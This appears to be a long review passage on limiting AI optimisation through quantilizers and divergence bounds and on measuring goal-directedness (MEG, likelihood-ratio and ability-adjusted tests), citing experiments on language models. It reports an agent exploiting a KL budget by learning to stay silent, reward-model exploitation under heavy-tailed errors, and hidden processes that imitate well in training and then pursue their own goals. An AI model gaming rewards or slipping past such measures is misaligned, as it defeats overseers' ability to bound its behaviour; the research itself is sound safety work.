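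A designer can avoid the problem by quantilizing whole plans. Choosing once from the best tenth of all nine-step plans raises the harm from 10^-9 to at most 10^-8. The designer can also divide the allowance among the steps, just as a developer could divide A_safe among answers. For example, nine steps at q = 0.77 together permit a factor of about ten. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) divides an allowance this way to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted text. One version caps the probability of each new token (a word or part of a word) at a multiple of its probability under a safe model, and the multiple at each step depends on how much of the total allowance is left.

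### A small average says little about rare catastrophes

Developers of language models usually limit a different quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the probability ratio between the new policy P and the base distribution D, averaged over what the new policy does:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a)/D(a)].

Suppose a policy raises the probability of a catastrophe from 10^-9 to 1% and scales everything else down slightly to make room. Its divergence is

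0.01 × ln(0.01/10^-9) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

The catastrophe has become ten million times as likely, but this adds little to the average, because the natural logarithm of ten million is only 16.1 and the average gives it a weight of 1%. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score of how well a goal predicts behaviour, is also an average, so it too can stay low when a rare catastrophe becomes much more likely.

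Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) say in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that this rise, from one in a billion to 1%, should cause much more concern than a rise from 1% to 2%. They reason that people already keep most truly devastating events below 1%, so events kept at one in a billion may be far worse than anything people have had to live with.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every action it can take 100 times as likely, so its divergence is 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100. It limits the probability of the one-in-a-billion catastrophe to one in ten million. Another policy with the same average divergence could raise that probability to 25%.

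Rényi divergence gives large ratios more weight than KL divergence does, so it lies between the average and the maximum. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio. The table shows how likely a catastrophe can become under a limit of 4.6 nats on each quantity.

| What the limit applies to | Base probability 10^-6 | Base probability 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 38% | 25% |
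| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1% | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

Drawing n samples from a language model and keeping the one that scores best is a common way to improve its answers, and it satisfies more than one kind of limit. No answer can become more than n times as likely as before, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives ln n − (n − 1)/n as an upper limit on the KL divergence from the original model. For 100 samples, that is 3.6 nats.

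The difference between average and worst case also affects how well training works. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to earn high scores from a reward model, which imitates human ratings imperfectly. Developers penalize KL divergence from the base model to keep the trained model from exploiting the reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in existing reward models were consistent with light tails, for which the penalty works. They think future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

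*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) offers a repair by proving that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward bounded, as long as the probability of extreme rewards falls off quickly enough.

### When the base distribution is itself a prediction

All these limits compare a system with its base distribution. Ideally that would be the behaviour of trusted people, but nobody has a formula for it, so developers train a model to predict it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution can make the limit ineffective.

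They first observe that an agent can be close to a good imitation without being close to the original. Suppose trusted people never sabotage a power grid, and a model that imitates them gives sabotage a 1% probability because it has too little data to rule it out. The divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model is a good imitation by the usual standard. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes sabotages the grid and they never do.

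Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Take any utility function and any event that has never happened before. Once the event happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible utility, by the imitator's own estimate, and stays close to the imitator. Its total KL divergence over the rest of its life is limited by

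K(utility function) + K(event) + K(a number used to find the policy) + a constant,

where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the item, up to a conversion of units. The limit doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or on how safe the people were.

To see why, consider the hypothesis "these people behave normally until the event, and then pursue this utility function as well as possible". It fits the data from before the event exactly as well as "these people behave normally", so that data can't lower its weight relative to the normal hypothesis. If its weight is 1%, an agent that switches to full optimisation when the event happens has a divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, over its entire life. A limit on the largest ratio doesn't help either. The imitator gives the switch a 1% chance, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make it certain. The cost bound still holds,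 but the base distribution is less safe than the people it imitates.

A safe limit on divergence can rise only extremely slowly with more training data, because new events keep happening and many have short descriptions, such as the first day of a new year. Cohen and colleagues proved that the description length of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

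They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and its divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once a few silent turns had set the pattern, staying silent added little divergence. The agent used most of its 20 nats to set that pattern. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching above this agent's 89% of the time.

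The agent with 10 nats did much the same with less success. Cohen and colleagues note that 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." The agent had therefore probably diverged further from real teachers than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was smaller. This is a good reason to measure divergence over a whole conversation rather than per token.

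The experiment is small and uses an old model. It also leaves part of the theory untested, since the theorem uses policies that are simple because they are optimal, and silence is simple for other reasons. But it shows that an optimiser can find and exploit a simple habit to which the base model gives too much probability.

### Using the lowest plausible probability

The remedy in the 2024 paper resembles the guardrail that takes a committee's highest estimate of harm. Here the committee is a set of plausible models of the trusted people, and the base distribution gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If three models give sabotage probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the base distribution gives it 0%. As long as the correct model is on the committee, the base distribution never overstates how likely the people are to do something. A limit relative to the base distribution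 is therefore also a limit relative to the people, whether it applies to the largest ratio or to KL divergence. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system can assign the remaining probability to asking a human for help.

This remedy builds on bounds that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved for an imitator with no optimiser on top. They showed that the imitator asks for help less and less often, and that events that are unlikely when the human acts remain unlikely when the imitator does. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of the human expert. It asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

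The general bound on unlikely events is far weaker than the toy example suggests. With two possible actions, 100 steps, a starting weight of 10% on the correct model and a committee cut-off of 0.01, the bound on an event's probability falls below 100% only if the event's probability under the human is less than about 10^-7,400. The theorem therefore provides no protection against a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion probability under the human. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think better rates may be possible. Their proof also requires the correct model to be among the hypotheses, which they accept is often unrealistic.

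In 2024 Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build the cautious base distribution for a large model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more practical route, starting from a policy already known to be safe, such as an earlier version of the system. The user sets a tolerable rate of violations, and the method works out how large the probability ratio between the new policy and the safe one may be. It estimates the violation rate from records of the safe policy's actions, giving more weight to actions the new policy would take more often. It starts with a strict limit on the ratio and loosens it, stopping before the estimated rate, plus a safety margin, exceeds the tolerance. The new system then discards some of its proposed actions at random to stay within the limit.

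This is close to a threshold calibrated to risk, since the limit comes from a stated tolerance and measured outcomes. Prinster and colleagues tested it on answering medical questions, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. A moderate limit sometimes improved the designs, because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that nobody could make. But catastrophes are too rare to show up in the records. If 10,000 records contain none, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the base rate is below 0.03%, and a ratio limit of 100 could raise that bound to 3%.

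### Imitation without an optimiser

Pure imitation corresponds to q = 1, where the bound permits no increase over the base distribution. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and few would accept extinction if they had that control. A system that gained control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training discourages bad imitation.

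Most of the paper rebuts six arguments that an imitator might be dangerous, without relying on the earlier bounds. Several of these arguments involve a goal-directed process inside the imitator. One is that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, so a part of the system might pursue accuracy as a goal and seize resources for it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation it belongs to. The simplest model of its situation would leave out the outside world, so the part would have no reason to try to control that world.

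Another of the six is that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might wrongly learn the simpler one. They answer that a predictor has to fit all its data, and even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to be sure of success.

That answer is compatible with the 2024 theorem, in which an imitator gives simple, inhuman behaviour a significant probability, because the two concern different systems. If an imitator gives a harmful switch a probability of one in a million, sampling from it will usually be safe, but an optimiser with an allowance of 14 nats can make the switch certain. Much of the danger then comes from the optimiser rather than from the small probability the imitator gives the switch.

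Cohen and Hutter are less certain about the argument that a hidden process might imitate well during training and pursue its own goal later. They expect training to remove such a process, because one that only ever approves a correct imitation does nothing useful, and a simpler network could do without it. They call this "not a knockdown argument", since it depends on how the network is built.

No human has gained total control, but none has had a realistic chance to either, so history also provides little evidence of what people would do if they had the chance. An imitator with far more money or computing power than any person has had would be in a situation its training data doesn't cover. But if many imitators appeared gradually and none had a large lead, no single one would be likely to get a realistic chance at total control.

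### Unsafe base distributions and more capable systems

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten one. A random apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has checked it. The essay also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If 1% of the apples are rotten and q is 0.01, every apple the quantilizer chooses from may be rotten. Human behaviour that is safe for one person may also be unsafe when a system repeats it many times. At a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per decision, a system that makes a billion independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, even before any optimisation.

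If the base distribution, the costs and q stay the same, greater capability can't break the cost bound, but it can bring the real risk closer to it. A weak system ranks plans badly, so a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution may stay near one in a million at q = 0.01. If the harmful plans score well, a stronger system may rank them all in the top 1%, which raises the risk to one in 10,000. A safety test on the weak system would miss this hundredfold increase, even though the bound allows for it.

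The costs can change too. A plan to manipulate a market is harmless if the system carries it out badly and disastrous if it carries it out well. Suppose better execution raises the share of plans that would cause a disaster from one in a million to one in 10,000. At q = 0.01, the bound on the risk of disaster rises from 0.01% to 1%. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.1%, the designer would have to raise the smallest acceptable q from 0.001 to 0.1, giving up much of the optimisation.

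Commercial pressure is likely to push q down. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expected that limiting optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a good human, who is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve the hard problems of quantum chemistry. If a solution turns up once in a billion human attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about 10^-9 to find it reliably, and the bound would then allow a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain.

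## Maximum entropy goal-directedness and what its numbers mean

The designer of a quantilizer chooses q and so knows how strongly the goal influences behaviour. Most AI systems have no such setting, so we have to estimate their goal-directedness from what they do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) proposed a score for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

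The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win than by tracing its code.

### How the score works

MEG compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. The first assumes that the system picks each option with equal probability, and the second assumes that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence. The score is how much more accurate the second prediction is than the first.

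The second prediction comes from a family of "soft-optimal" policies. For a single decision, a soft-optimal policy chooses option a with probability

π_β(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of option a and the sum runs over all options b. The rationality parameter β sets the competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β approaches infinity it always picks the best option. A negative β favours worse options. Among all policies that earn a given average utility, the soft-optimal one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. When there are several decisions in a row, U(a) also includes the value of later choices.

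If π is the system's actual policy and n is the number of options at each decision, then

MEG = max over β of the average, under π, of Σ [ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)],

with the sum running over decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log-probability of that prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that moves towards it 60% of the time scores 0.02.

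A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could separate avoiding from seeking. They also prove that random behaviour scores zero, that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, and that the highest possible score is the sum of ln n over all decisions.

The algorithm for computing the score starts with a guess for β and finds the soft-optimal policy by working backwards from the last decision. If the real system earns more utility on average than this policy, the algorithm raises β, and if it earns less, the algorithm lowers β, until the two averages match. Two policies with the same average utility therefore get the same score, however differently they behave. The procedure can't settle on a false maximum, because the quality of the prediction has a single peak as β varies.

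Often nobody knows which goal to test. A content recommender might be trying to change its users' tastes, for example, but in an unknown direction. MEG is then the highest score for any utility function in a chosen class, and a neural network can be used to search the class. The search may miss the best function, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the true score. A threshold claim needs an upper bound, because the developer has to show that the score is below a limit.

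### Small per decision, large in total

Scores add up over decisions. A mouse that makes 1,000 independent choices and moves towards the cheese 60% of the time has a total score of about 20 nats. A record of those choices would typically be hundreds of millions of times more likely if the mouse leans towards the cheese than if it moves at random. A mouse that always gets the cheese reaches the same total after 29 choices.

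The first mouse would pass a limit of 0.1 nats per decision and the second would fail it, while both would fail a limit of 10 nats in total. Yet the first mouse has a larger effect on the world, because it gets about 100 more pieces of cheese than it would by chance, and the second gets only 14 or 15 more. A low score per decision is therefore weak evidence of safety if a system makes millions of decisions and their effects accumulate.

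The score also shrinks faster than the lean, because near 50% it is roughly twice the square of the lean. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 51% of the time has a tenth of the lean of one that does so 60% of the time, but only a hundredth of the score, 0.0002 nats. If harm rises in proportion to the lean, tightening the limit on the score by a factor of 100 reduces the permitted harm only by a factor of ten.

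### Two experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach a goal in the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. It gains 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. On 30% of moves, wind carries it an extra square upwards, towards the cliff.

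The first experiment mixed random moves into an optimal policy. The agent scored 2.4 nats for the environment's own rewards with 10% random moves, 0.20 with 50%, and 0.008 with 90%. A fully optimal agent scored 37.8 in the second experiment, so making one move in ten at random removed more than nine-tenths of the score. The score depends on average reward, and mistakes beside a cliff lose a lot of it, which probably explains much of the drop.

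A low score can thus reflect a lack of skill rather than indifference to the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing an agent's performance with the best its abilities would allow.

Searching over utility functions gave much higher scores, such as 26.1 nats when 10% of moves were random and 2.9 nats when 50% were. Someone who tested only the official goal would have missed most of the pattern in the agent's behaviour.

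The second experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, and scored an optimal agent each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual rewards (nats) | Best score found by searching (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Easier goals scored lower, though the decline was not quite steady. When many policies do well at a task, success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for it. The scores in the last column stayed high because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its route better than the full goal did. In the first row, the search fell short of the 37.8 nats that the actual rewards achieve, which illustrates why its results are only lower bounds.

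The difficulty of an outcome can greatly affect the score. In a deterministic environment, an agent that always brings about an outcome scores 0.69 nats if random behaviour would do so half the time, and 13.8 nats if random behaviour would do so one time in a million. An agent that always breaks a fragile vase could therefore score far lower than one that always solves a puzzle, even if breaking the vase is the only harm anyone cares about.

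### Whether a cut-off in nats could track risk

A cut-off in nats can't depend on how bad an outcome is, because rescaling the utilities leaves MEG unchanged. Multiplying every utility by a million divides the best-fitting β by a million. A system that picks the worse of two outcomes 60% of the time scores 0.02 nats whether the worse outcome is a late parcel or a burst dam.

One way around this is to score the system on the disaster itself, with a utility of 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose random behaviour would cause the disaster with probability r. A system that causes it with a higher probability p then scores at least

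p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)].

This conclusion follows from MacDermott and colleagues' definition, though they don't draw it themselves. If r is one in a billion and people will tolerate a 0.1% risk, a limit of 0.013 nats is strict enough. That limit applies to the total over the whole deployment, yet it is lower than the 60% mouse's score for a single move.

This cut-off does correspond to risk, but it is circular. Computing the score requires the system's average utility, which here is the probability of the disaster. Anyone who knew that probability could compare it with the 0.1% directly.

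Random behaviour is also a strange baseline for safety. A careful surgeon's movements are far from random, and random movements of a scalpel would be lethal. A high MEG score may only mean that a system is good at something harmless. A quantilizer's base distribution, by contrast, is supposed to be at least tolerably safe, so departing from it gives up some assurance of safety.

Rare behaviour barely changes the average score, much as a rare catastrophe barely changes KL divergence. Suppose a bell rings before one choice in a thousand, and a mouse always goes for the cheese when it rings but otherwise moves at random. Tested on the goal of getting cheese, the mouse scores 0.0000005 nats per choice. Even if the tester guesses the right goal, getting cheese when the bell rings, the score is only 0.0007. Over a million choices, the mouse would still be fully goal-directed about 1,000 times.

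The steering that a given limit permits also depends on the number of options. A limit of 0.1 nats lets a system with two options choose its favourite up to 72% of the time, or 1.4 times as often as by chance. With 1,000 options, the same limit allows up to 3.7%, which is 37 times as often as by chance. More capable systems usually have more options, so a fixed limit can permit stronger steering as capability grows. The damage that the favourite option would do may also grow without changing the score.

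Scores also depend on which variables the tester measures. Any deterministic system can be perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, because some utility function rewards exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. A system can also get a low score while strongly pursuing something the tester didn't measure. They advise treating MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

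One theorem about maximum entropy goal-directedness reduces how far ahead a tester has to look. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for tomorrow's events as for next week's. A low score for tomorrow, over all possible utility functions, would therefore rule out a high score for anything later. A Predictor can affect the world only through its answers, but applying the theorem to them gives no useful limit, because even a harmless system can get the maximum score for its own outputs.

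Nearly identical policies can score very differently. Suppose two robots behave the same way in every room of a building, working hard in the workshop and wandering in the hall. They differ only at the front door, where one turns into the workshop and the other into the hall. The first scores high and the second close to zero, even though the second would go to the workshop and act just like the first if the hall door were locked.

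### Goals compared with simple rules

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes an older test of whether a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. An observer watches a triangle move around a simulated grid with four balloons. The observer starts with even odds that the triangle is a "device", which chooses each move based on its last move and the square in front of it, or an "agent", which heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the triangle is an agent.

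When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured a device by 19 nats. When it went straight to a balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by 6.9 nats, which left about a 0.1% chance that it was a device. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device.

This test avoids a false positive that MEG could produce. Running in circles is far from random, so a utility function that rewards the squares along the path would probably give it a clearly positive MEG score, even though a short reactive rule explains the behaviour better.

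The result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers, as Orseau and colleagues intended. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who assumed a single fixed goal would favour the hypothesis that the triangle was a device by 28 nats, while one who allowed for changes of goal would favour the hypothesis that it was an agent by 34 nats.

The probability that a system is an agent also doesn't measure how strongly it pursues a goal. If a goal-based model predicts each move only 0.02 nats better than the best reactive rule does, 350 moves raise the probability from 50% to 99.9%. Under a limit on this probability, a system with a very weak drive would fail after long observation, and one with a strong drive might pass after a short look.

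Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a likelihood ratio that doesn't require the tester to name a goal. They generate some policies by choosing actions at random, and others by choosing reward functions at random and finding a near-optimal policy for each. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first, so a score of 1 favors neither. Nobody can list every possible reward function, so they train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier assigns an 80% probability that a policy came from the second method, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

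The first test of this used 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue to whether a policy came from a reward was how often it stayed in the same state. Policies that came from rewards did so less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

In a later test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in policies for a simulated taxi, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier's scores should have fallen, but they stayed about the same. They also stayed the same after a more thorough scrambling that preserved only the places where the taxi stood still. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifier was probably measuring how often the taxi stayed put. If so, a cut-off on its scores would have passed or failed taxis based on how often they stood still rather than how goal-directed they were.

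"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also considers the objection that a goal-directed policy might have only low-impact goals. It replies, with what it calls a loose argument, that short-sighted policies tend to score low, because a short-sighted goal suits many policies equally well and so makes no single one of them likely. This argument doesn't cover far-sighted but harmless goals. A long-term plan to win a chess tournament, for example, could score as high as one to disable a power grid.

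### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they support this with several variations on the mouse example. In one, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Pursuing the goal then looks the same as behaving at random, as it does in a maze without cheese.

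A defender of MEG can accept a score of zero in these cases. The stone has only one option, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The mouse has two options, but neither changes its fate. If nothing a system does in a given setting affects an outcome, its goals can't make that outcome more likely there.

How finely to describe a goal is a harder question. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or any food. CliffWorld has the same ambiguity, since the agent's route fits the goal of reaching any of four squares and fits the goal of reaching the nearest ones even better. Experiments can narrow the possibilities, for instance by offering the mouse other food. A safety argument may not need a unique answer, because if the probability of harm is low under every plausible description of the goal, it doesn't matter which one is right.

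Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice competing for the same cheese is more troublesome. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy. Game theory offers ways to analyse such cases, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A tester could hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat it as part of the environment and score the other, but the score may no longer apply once the first mouse adapts. The same problem would arise with a Predictor, because people and other AI systems will adapt to its forecasts.

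They also doubt that looking inside a system would answer the question. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that very different weights can implement the same goal. This is weak evidence that goals are undetectable, because running the networks on a few examples would probably have revealed the task.

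*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference. Before calling something an agent, an observer has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, which causes to consider, which goals count as meaningful and which changes count as adapting. For example, a thermostat stuck at 20°C perfectly fits the goal of setting the room to 20°C. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues think the choice of principle is arbitrary.

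A threshold can still work when the measure is relative in this way. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to similar doubts that a formal measure at least makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to treating these measures as practical tools if users state their assumptions and keep to appropriate settings.

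A regulator would then have to write the frame into the rule, including the system's boundary, the outcomes, the test situations and the baseline. The boundary matters for Scientist AI because a score for the Predictor alone wouldn't cover an agent built around it. The road is the obvious frame for drivers, but AI systems don't have an equally obvious one yet.

### From test situations to new ones

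Agreeing on a frame doesn't tell us how a system will behave outside the test. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on such predictions, even for an agent that always does what it believes is best.

In their example, a medical AI knows exactly how well each of two treatments works in ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well. For these patients, one model predicts success rates of 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second, while the other predicts 80% and 40%. An observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it uses, so they can't tell which treatment it will choose.

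Bellot and colleagues also found the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in this kind of case. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the original environment. Opportunities to escape human control would presumably be rare in any test, so the condition is likely to fail for them. They also proved that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone how harmful an AI believes its actions to be.

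Evidence from inside a system could fill some of these gaps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decodes a language model's internal map of a grid it had to cross. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about the grid. But edits to the model's internal state changed its moves only when applied to every layer at once, and the paper leaves open whether the decoded map causes the model's choices.

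## Tests of goal-directedness in language models

A low MEG score can simply reflect a lack of skill, so Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and colleagues take ability into account in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They measure how fully a model uses its abilities on tasks that require several of them together. A weak model that uses its abilities fully can therefore score higher than a strong one that doesn't.

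### How the score allows for ability

Write R for a model's average result on a task, R_random for the average result of random choices, and R_able for the average result the model would get by making full use of its relevant abilities. The score is

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

Random behaviour scores 0 and full use of ability scores 1. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated the model.

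Suppose the task is to stack the two tallest of five blocks, whose heights are drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 cm. On average, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Models A and B both average 16.5 cm. Model A measures blocks poorly even when that is its only job, and 16.5 cm is the best it could do, so it scores 1.5/1.5 = 1. Model B measures almost perfectly when that is its only job and could reach 17.5 cm, so it scores 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. MEG would give both models the same score for tower height.

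Everitt and colleagues estimate R_able from subtasks. In the block-stacking world they built, each measurement of a block is off by a random amount, typically about 10%, and a model can take any number of measurements. They first ask the model only to find a block's height, and record its errors. Then they simulate a builder that makes the same errors but always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest, and have it build 10,000 towers.

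They used four tasks, with three to five blocks each:

- Information Gathering asks for the tallest possible tower of two blocks, whose heights the model has to measure.
- Cognitive Effort gives the heights and asks how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Plan and Execute also has the model build those towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
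- The Combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

### Scores of the 2025 models

The team tested eight models in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None clearly reached a full score on Information Gathering or the Combined task, although several did on Cognitive Effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest overall. A forum post about the study, *GDM paper*, puts those two above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and criticizes the test as already mostly saturated. There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models. If the post is right, those models would probably all score near the full score, and the test would hardly distinguish between them.

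Most of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but lost points when they also had to choose the towers, doing no better than other models.

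A low score might have causes other than a lack of drive. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, finds that agents that can do the subtasks often still fail the whole task, partly because they don't notice and undo early errors. Everitt and colleagues tested whether long conversations caused the low scores by giving the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length isn't the whole explanation. The review's explanation fits the tower-building failures quite well, but fits the skipped measurements less well, since measuring again was easy and at least one model had noted the need for it.

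The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with a few exceptions, when the researchers measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept collapsing. They take this as a sign that goal-directedness depends more on the model than on the task. But every task involved stacking blocks, and they would like to see tests on hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

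Encouragement made a moderate difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell short of its estimated best.

### A grid, a goal and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour, whereas Everitt's team inferred ability from behaviour alone. Arghal and Chen's team had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid one square at a time towards a marked goal. The model received the whole grid as text. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from no walls to full mazes, and the model tried each one ten times.

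On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on the largest. The share was 100% on open grids and 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no detectable difference, so the model wasn't relying on familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67% of the time. If the model had no other reason to favour either path, this is a bias of about 0.7 nats towards a key it was not asked to collect, which fits the Scientist AI proposal's definition of a preference.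 Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To find out what information the model held about the grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads information from a model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly. On average, it located the model and the goal to within two squares, even on the largest grids. The model's moves fitted the map reconstructed by the probe slightly less well than the real grid (about 83% against 87%).

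The probe was more useful for explaining mistakes. In grids with few walls, 88% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, compared with 37% in mazes. Only one of the four directions is right at any point in a maze, so about 25% of moves would be right on a random map by chance. The idea that the model was pursuing its goal with a bad map is therefore less convincing for mazes, where it made the most mistakes.

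Another probe, used to detect plans, correctly predicted the next five moves in 7.3% of attempts before the model began its written reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting long sequences.

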